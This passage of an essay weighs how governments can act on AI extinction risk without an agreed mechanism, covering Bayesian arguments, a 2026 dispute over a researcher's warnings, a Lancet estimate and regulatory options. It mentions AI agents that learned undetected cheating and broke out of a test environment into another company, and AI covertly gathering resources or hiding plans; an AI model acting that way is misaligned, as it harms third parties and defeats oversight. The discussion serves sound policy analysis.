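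p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p))

The figures below start from a probability of 10%. They are invented to illustrate the rule and are not estimates of the risk.

| Chance that a search would find a real path | Probability of a path after finding none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 / 0.99 ≈ 9% |
| 0 | 0.10 / 1.00 = 10% |

Soares's argument can explain why a fruitless search for a way AI could kill people is hardly reassuring, but that failure doesn't make the danger more probable.

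Failing to find a path from advanced AI to human deaths could make the danger more probable only if searches were more likely to fail when the danger was real than when it wasn't. This might happen if an AI were already hiding its plans from researchers, but then the evidence of danger would be signs of concealment, not the failure to find a path.

People may also be confusing two different searches. Suppose researchers look for a convincing argument that advanced AI is safe, and would find one half the time if it were. If they fail, the same rule raises the probability of danger from 10% to

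0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

We currently have neither a good argument that AI is safe nor an account of how it would lead to disaster. The lack of a safety argument can be a reason for more concern, while the lack of an account of disaster is a reason for slightly less. Someone who says "we don't understand these systems, and that worries me" may well be reasoning correctly, but the worry comes from the missing safety argument.

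Bayes' rule doesn't affect the claim about defence, which concerns what people can do about a danger rather than how likely it is. Suppose that two threats each have a 5% chance of arising. People understand one of them and have defences that would stop it four times in five, which leaves a 1% chance of disaster. They don't know how the other would work and have no defence against it, so its chance of causing disaster stays at 5%. An unknown method can therefore deserve more attention than a known one that is just as likely to be tried. However, many different methods would require an AI to secretly gain money, computers and human helpers, and people can watch for those steps without knowing what would come next.

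The claim about uncertainty also holds. When the steps are known, analysts can narrow their estimates by testing pumps or measuring how much soot a fire produces. Without the steps, one expert can say 0.1% and another 25%, and neither can point to a mistake in the other's estimate. The same caution applies to anyone who gives a tiny probability with great confidence, according to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for model uncertainty.

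But wider uncertainty includes low probabilities as well as high ones. It counts equally against certainty that AI could never kill everyone and against a book title's claim that everyone dies. Soares told CNN that he considers extinction the most likely outcome. To justify that view, he needs evidence that the five conditions on which the chess comparison depends hold, and our inability to guess an AI's moves is not evidence for any of them.

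## The dispute of autumn 2026 and how to decide without an agreed mechanism

Until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, mostly specialists debated whether anyone could say in advance how AI would kill people. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views two days later.

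Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He left two months before his shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. That makes it hard to accuse him of talking up Anthropic's value, though he could still be wrong.

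Coxon said little in the post about how people would die. He predicted systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Like Bengio's list, this describes abilities but not the steps to human deaths, so it is grade 4 on the four-grade clarity scale. According to Gulf News, Coxon wrote later that month that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

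### The question reaches the general press

The same week, Axios asked the critics' old question of how, "exactly", AI would kill us all, this time for a mass audience. It answered that people might misuse AI or lose control of it. Business Today summarised an analysis in MIT Technology Review whose contributors disagreed. One saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone based on what it can do today. Another pointed out that some developments once dismissed as speculative had since become more plausible. Both could be right, since the first was talking about present systems and the second about how far to trust such judgements in future.

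Earlier warnings from insiders had not spread like this. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's resignation with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and most people were still marvelling at it. By early 2026 polls showed that most Americans opposed new data centres, so a warning about AI reached people who already disliked the industry. Forlini adds that the attack on Hugging Face had given the public a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. These are good explanations of the publicity, but none of them involves a new account of how people would die, and the number of views is not evidence about the danger.

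Forlini complained that Coxon had offered no proof. Coxon named no project that a company could shut down, published no emails and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and another reporter, Ian Krietzberg, said Coxon had not revealed any wrongdoing by either company.

These complaints concern two different gaps. An employee might well have documents showing that managers ignored a warning, and it is fair to ask Coxon for them. But no document in Anthropic's files would show how a future system will kill eight billion people, because nobody knows. Forlini thought Coxon's vagueness had one advantage, because other researchers might now feel able to speak without proving everything first.

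Some experts rejected the scenarios altogether. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI council on frontier risks, told Gulf News that the arguments "don't really hold water". He thought the companies found them useful for recruiting a certain type of person. That might explain why the arguments are popular inside the companies, but it doesn't show where they go wrong.

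### Acting on the dangers people already understand

Most commentators treated the warnings as either true or a marketing trick. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a third possibility, that the people giving them are sincere but mistaken, and are hurting the cause of AI safety. They still think the well-understood dangers alone are reason enough for governments to invest far more in protection against AI.

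Pandemics are Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known example, but they consider cybersecurity worse because specialists there have no tradition of modelling disasters that spread from one system to the next. Insurers know about the problem, and the Lloyd's market in London does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks. Years before current AI agents existed, Narayanan taught his students at Princeton that a chain of failures could bring down almost the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor therefore take seriously Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. Some other experts call the warning far-fetched, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it deserves study at the very least.

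They object to extinction warnings partly because of how much attention the warnings get. News of the summer's attacks by AI agents made a few headlines, while Coxon's post spread much more widely. They explain that hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is visceral. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about half a percent say AI or computers.

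But the same facts can support Coxon. If a real attack by AI agents got so little attention, extinction warnings can't have drawn much attention away from it, and they may be the only thing that makes people listen. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case about the political response, because a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence would not help a hospital recover from a cyberattack. In one of the first political responses to Coxon, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce such a bill, according to Fortune.

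Breakthrough Journal, the magazine of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank in California, argues that people should judge AI by the catastrophes it could cause rather than by the risk of extinction. Its writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent their careers separating real environmental dangers from exaggerated ones. They have found that new risks usually resemble old ones and that remedies are more readily available than either side thinks.

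They apply this to the Hugging Face attack. In their account, training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured test environment, with its normal safeguards switched off. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks, and see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in any model sold with reasonable safeguards.

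This explains the incident without assuming that the agents had mysterious desires. But test pilots fly over deserts so that a crash hurts nobody else, whereas these agents broke into a company that had no part in the test. The explanation is also not very reassuring, because if ordinary training can teach a system to cheat and hide it, future systems may learn to do the same.

Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who supports regulating AI, thinks people fear the wrong thing. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), he applies the formula of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and argues that if AI helps someone make a supervirus, the hazard is the virus, because that is what kills people. And if a supervirus is possible at all, someone may eventually make one without AI. He concludes that people who are serious about the danger should urgently demand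 better public health institutions and nuclear disarmament.

He is right that defences against a virus work whoever designed it. But "eventually" hides a lot. Suppose AI makes a supervirus possible in 2035 instead of 2060, and that once it is possible there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone releases one. The 25 extra years add

1 − 0.999²⁵ ≈ 2.5%

to the chance of a disaster, and they also take away 25 years in which to prepare. Benthall's approach also works less well for loss of control, where nobody can say what the direct hazard would be. He suggests studying how some groups of people have dominated others, and how easily humans could sabotage the supply of power and parts to hostile machines.

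### The *Lancet* commission puts a number on it

The *Lancet* commission on threats to health presented its results in Berlin on 11 October 2026, a month after Coxon's post. IHME, the American health research institute whose director co-chairs the commission, had announced the project in December 2022. The announcement listed pandemics, climate change, conflict and obesity among the threats to study but did not mention AI (IHME, 2022). By 2026, the commission thought malicious use of AI was one of only two threats that could cause human extinction by 2100.

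The commission measured each threat in disability-adjusted life-years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the commission estimated the expected loss from 2025 to 2100 in plausible worst and best scenarios, then took the difference. If a disease would take away five billion healthy years in the worst scenario and two billion in the best, the difference of three billion depends on what people do.

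According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the result for malicious use of AI was about 10.4 billion years, roughly the same as for natural pandemics or obesity. So on this measure AI belongs beside pandemics, as the 2023 statement said. But the estimate for AI is theoretical, because malicious use of AI has never happened on a global scale, while the estimate for obesity comes largely from data on people who are ill now. The forecasters who worked with the commission also disagreed widely about AI.

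A single total also doesn't show what kind of disaster to prepare for. Suppose the 8 billion people alive would otherwise have 40 healthy years left each, or 320 billion years in total. A 3% chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 9.6 billion years. A 30% chance of a disaster that kills one person in ten gives the same expected loss. Most people would want different preparations for the two, since survivors of the second would need food, medicine and working power stations.

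The category is a little odd. It covers AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on hospitals and banks, which are misuse. But in the passages Common Dreams quotes, the commission also includes "loss of control" to an AI that decides to disempower or eliminate people, which could happen without anyone acting maliciously. The accompanying editorial in *The Lancet* says the likelihood of both extinction threats "remains low". The commission gives a scenario for each route, which is grade 3. Its authority as a medical body adds little to the evidence for any of the steps.

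### Expected value and invented probabilities

Governments have to choose before this dispute ends. The commission's method is a form of expected value, the most common way to decide when the outcome is uncertain. It gives enormous numbers when applied to extinction. Gowers, for example, calculated that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives in expectation. If $5,000 spent elsewhere could save one life, a measure that achieved this cut would be worth up to $40 billion.

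The main objection is that someone has to guess how much the measure cuts the risk. If the true cut were a thousand times smaller, the measure would be worth only $40 million, and no experiment can show which figure is right. Guessing becomes a bigger problem when people count future generations. *The Beginning of History*, an essay in Foreign Affairs by the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates that if humans last as long as a typical mammal species, a thousand people will live in the future for each person alive today. That is eight trillion people, so a measure that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in a billion would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Anyone could claim an effect that small for almost any project, and nobody could prove them wrong.

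One reply is that the disputed probabilities for AI are not tiny. Hubinger's estimate is above 10%, and even the sceptical forecasters in the 2022 tournament had a median of 0.38%. This addresses the worry that the numbers are tiny but not the worry that they are invented, since most published figures are guesses. Another reply, which Ord and colleagues made using the example of dropping a pencil, is that wild possibilities cancel out unless a mechanism favours one side.

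It is more useful to run the calculation backwards. Instead of guessing the probability, we can work out how large the reduction in risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost, and then ask whether people disagree about that. Suppose a reporting scheme costs $1 billion over ten years. At $5,000 a life, the money could have saved 200,000 people, so it has to lower the risk of extinction by one in 40,000, even if it does no other good. A worldwide halt is very different. Suppose it delays medical advances that would have saved a million people a year for ten years. The loss is ten million lives, and the halt has to lower the risk by

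10,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.125 percentage points

For an expert who puts the risk at 3%, the median in that tournament, the halt would have to remove about a twenty-fourth of the risk to be worth it. For a superforecaster at 0.38%, it would have to remove a third. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, the halt would not be worth it even if it removed all of the risk. A halt might also only postpone the danger. So people who disagree greatly about the probability can still agree on reporting, but they can't agree on a halt without first settling the probability, and nobody knows how to do that.

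### Precaution and the worst case

Some people would rather not use probabilities at all. One alternative is the precautionary principle, which doesn't require full proof of harm before acting. Lazar and colleagues were willing to apply it to AI.

The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. It would require a ban on advanced AI because AI might cause a catastrophe. But a ban might also cause one, for instance if a pandemic killed millions who could have had a vaccine that AI helped to design. The principle requires us to prevent both harms even without full proof of either, which is impossible.

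Defenders can instead adopt a weaker version, which only stops a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. That is reasonable and would allow action on a danger even at grade 4, but it doesn't specify which action to take. A minister could comply by funding a small research programme or by banning large data centres.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, gives a definite answer. It is unworkable as a general rule, because someone who followed it would never cross a road to see a friend. In his later work, Sunstein defends it only when the worst outcome is catastrophic, nobody can put a sensible probability on it, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much.

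AI seems to meet the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the measure, because measures range from incident reporting, which places very little burden on a company, to giving up advanced AI, which would be a great loss to everyone.

A ban could also end in extinction if careful countries obeyed it and a careless one secretly ignored it. Supporters of a ban leave this possibility out when they compare a world where AI might kill everyone with one where it doesn't exist. Once it is included, both options have the same worst case, and maximin can't choose between them. We could try to break the tie by counting only worst cases that reach a certain grade. Requiring grade 3 excludes the pencil, for which nobody has written a scenario, but not the secret project, which is about as easy to describe as an AI takeover. Requiring grade 2 excludes both, but it also removes most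 of the reason for the ban. Someone who favours a ban on these grounds therefore needs to show that other countries could detect a secret project in time, which depends more on inspections and computer chips than on superintelligence.

### Measures that pay off on every view

A third approach is to look for measures that would be worth taking whoever turns out to be right. Earlier disease detection would help against a natural pandemic, a terrorist's virus or a germ that an AI designed. Checks on synthetic DNA orders, stronger defences for power grids and fewer nuclear warheads would also be worthwhile either way. Benthall, the Breakthrough writers, and Narayanan and Kapoor all argue for this kind of work. MacAskill's essay similarly proposes holding back dangerous technological work while paying to speed up inventions that protect against it.

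Such a list has an obvious weakness, because it leaves out measures that would help only if Coxon is right. Vaccines and spare electrical transformers are of some use against many kinds of attack, but they won't correct an AI that has the wrong aims. A government that stuck to this approach would prepare thoroughly for the dangers sceptics accept, but hardly at all for an AI with the wrong aims, which is the danger they deny. A government can also use the approach as an excuse to do little, since it can always find someone who objects to anything expensive.

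Its supporters can answer that these measures can start now and that some produce evidence. If companies have to report every case in which an agent breaks out of its limits, in five years both sides will know whether such cases have become more frequent or more serious. They would learn more about the middle of the pathway from those reports than from another five years of argument. Five years may be too long to wait for someone who shares Hubinger's view of the next decade.

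### What each measure requires

The measures under discussion range from incident reporting, which is a light burden, through testing by outsiders and licensing, to a treaty or ban, which is a very heavy one. The table gives a judgement of the vaguest grade of pathway that would justify each measure under each rule, on a scale from 1 (clearest) to 4 (vaguest).

| Measure | Expected value | Precaution, for catastrophes only | Must pay off on every view |
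|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Grade 4 | Grade 4 | Grade 1, but only for smaller harms |
| Outside testing | Grade 3 | Grade 3 | Grade 3, with some steps tested |
| Licensing | Grade 3, with some steps tested | Grade 3 | Grade 2 for a catastrophe |
| Treaty or ban | Grade 3, plus a probability that people can defend | Grade 3, plus a way to catch cheats | Grade 2 for extinction |

Incident reporting is easy to justify because it doesn't depend on the argument about extinction or on a belief in superintelligence. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, so the smaller harm is grade 1, and a regulator could use the reports to learn how often this happens.

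Outside testers need at least a scenario so that they know what to test for. They can't design a test from the argument that a clever enough AI would find some way to kill us. This is why there have been many more experiments on AI and biological weapons than on loss of control.

Licensing requires a regulator to say which systems need a licence. Newport, a computer scientist who objected to the tone of the September warnings, offers a possible starting point. He thinks the danger lies in one narrow type of system, an agent with dangerous tools that runs for days without supervision and keeps prompting a language model for bolder things to try. Benthall doubts that even this is precise enough, and asks how long the run must be and how dangerous the tools. Those are fair questions, but regulators routinely answer similar ones about chemicals and aircraft. A rule for such agents would not cover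 ordinary chatbots, which might meet some of Ng's objections to licensing but would do little about a person who asks a chatbot for help with a virus.

A ban is the hardest measure to justify under any of the three rules. The biological pathway is grade 3 with several tested steps, which is enough to justify testing and probably some licensing. Loss of control is a weak grade 3, and a ban based on it also needs a probability under the expected-value rule and working inspections under the precautionary rule. The third rule would almost never permit a ban, because a ban gives up so much that it can be worthwhile on every view only when almost nobody doubts the danger.

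Requiring a high grade before acting also carries a risk. The evidence that would lift loss of control to grade 2 might include an AI that takes over a large industrial system and resists attempts to remove it, and by then a ban might come too late. This is the best argument for paying attention to the weaker grades. It applies most to preparations that take years, such as working out how one country could check another's data centres, which governments can do without deciding whether to use the results.

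### What governments do now

Governments already use most of these measures for nuclear technology and pandemics. They license reactors, and international inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. International health rules require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying an event that could become an international emergency. The organisation's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* lists the agreement among the main developments of that year. A treaty in force since 1975 bans biological weapons, though it has no inspectors.

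So far, AI laws have mostly adopted the first two measures. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Legislators could agree on that threshold without taking a position on extinction, and it is far below the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used. Neither law requires a licence to build a powerful model. China comes closer by requiring companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the authorities are largely concerned with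 its political output.

There is much less international agreement. After Coxon's resignation, a British government spokesperson said that no country could tackle such risks alone, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. The same month, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The Russian article *Может ли ИИ уничтожить человечество?* ("Could AI destroy humanity?") reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. Companies aren't bound by their own warnings either. Anthropic warned in its share offering documents that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity", CNN notes, and continued to sell them.

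The two countries have agreed on one point, where the path from AI to deaths is short. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the use of AI in nuclear command systems the most serious long-term risk from military AI. It is easy to see how a false alarm might lead to a launch, and neither government gives up much by promising to keep a person in charge. But no inspectors check that the promise is kept, and it would not prevent an officer from trusting a faulty AI warning.

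A clear mechanism has not been enough to get rid of nuclear weapons. None of the nine countries that have them has joined the 2017 treaty banning them, although the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki are grade 1, while scientists gave up mirror bacteria at grade 3 because they were losing very little. Governments that want to keep their nuclear weapons know that warheads kill people, but they fear being without them while a rival has them. A government that thinks of advanced AI in the same way would probably resist a ban even if someone explained exactly how the technology could kill everyone.
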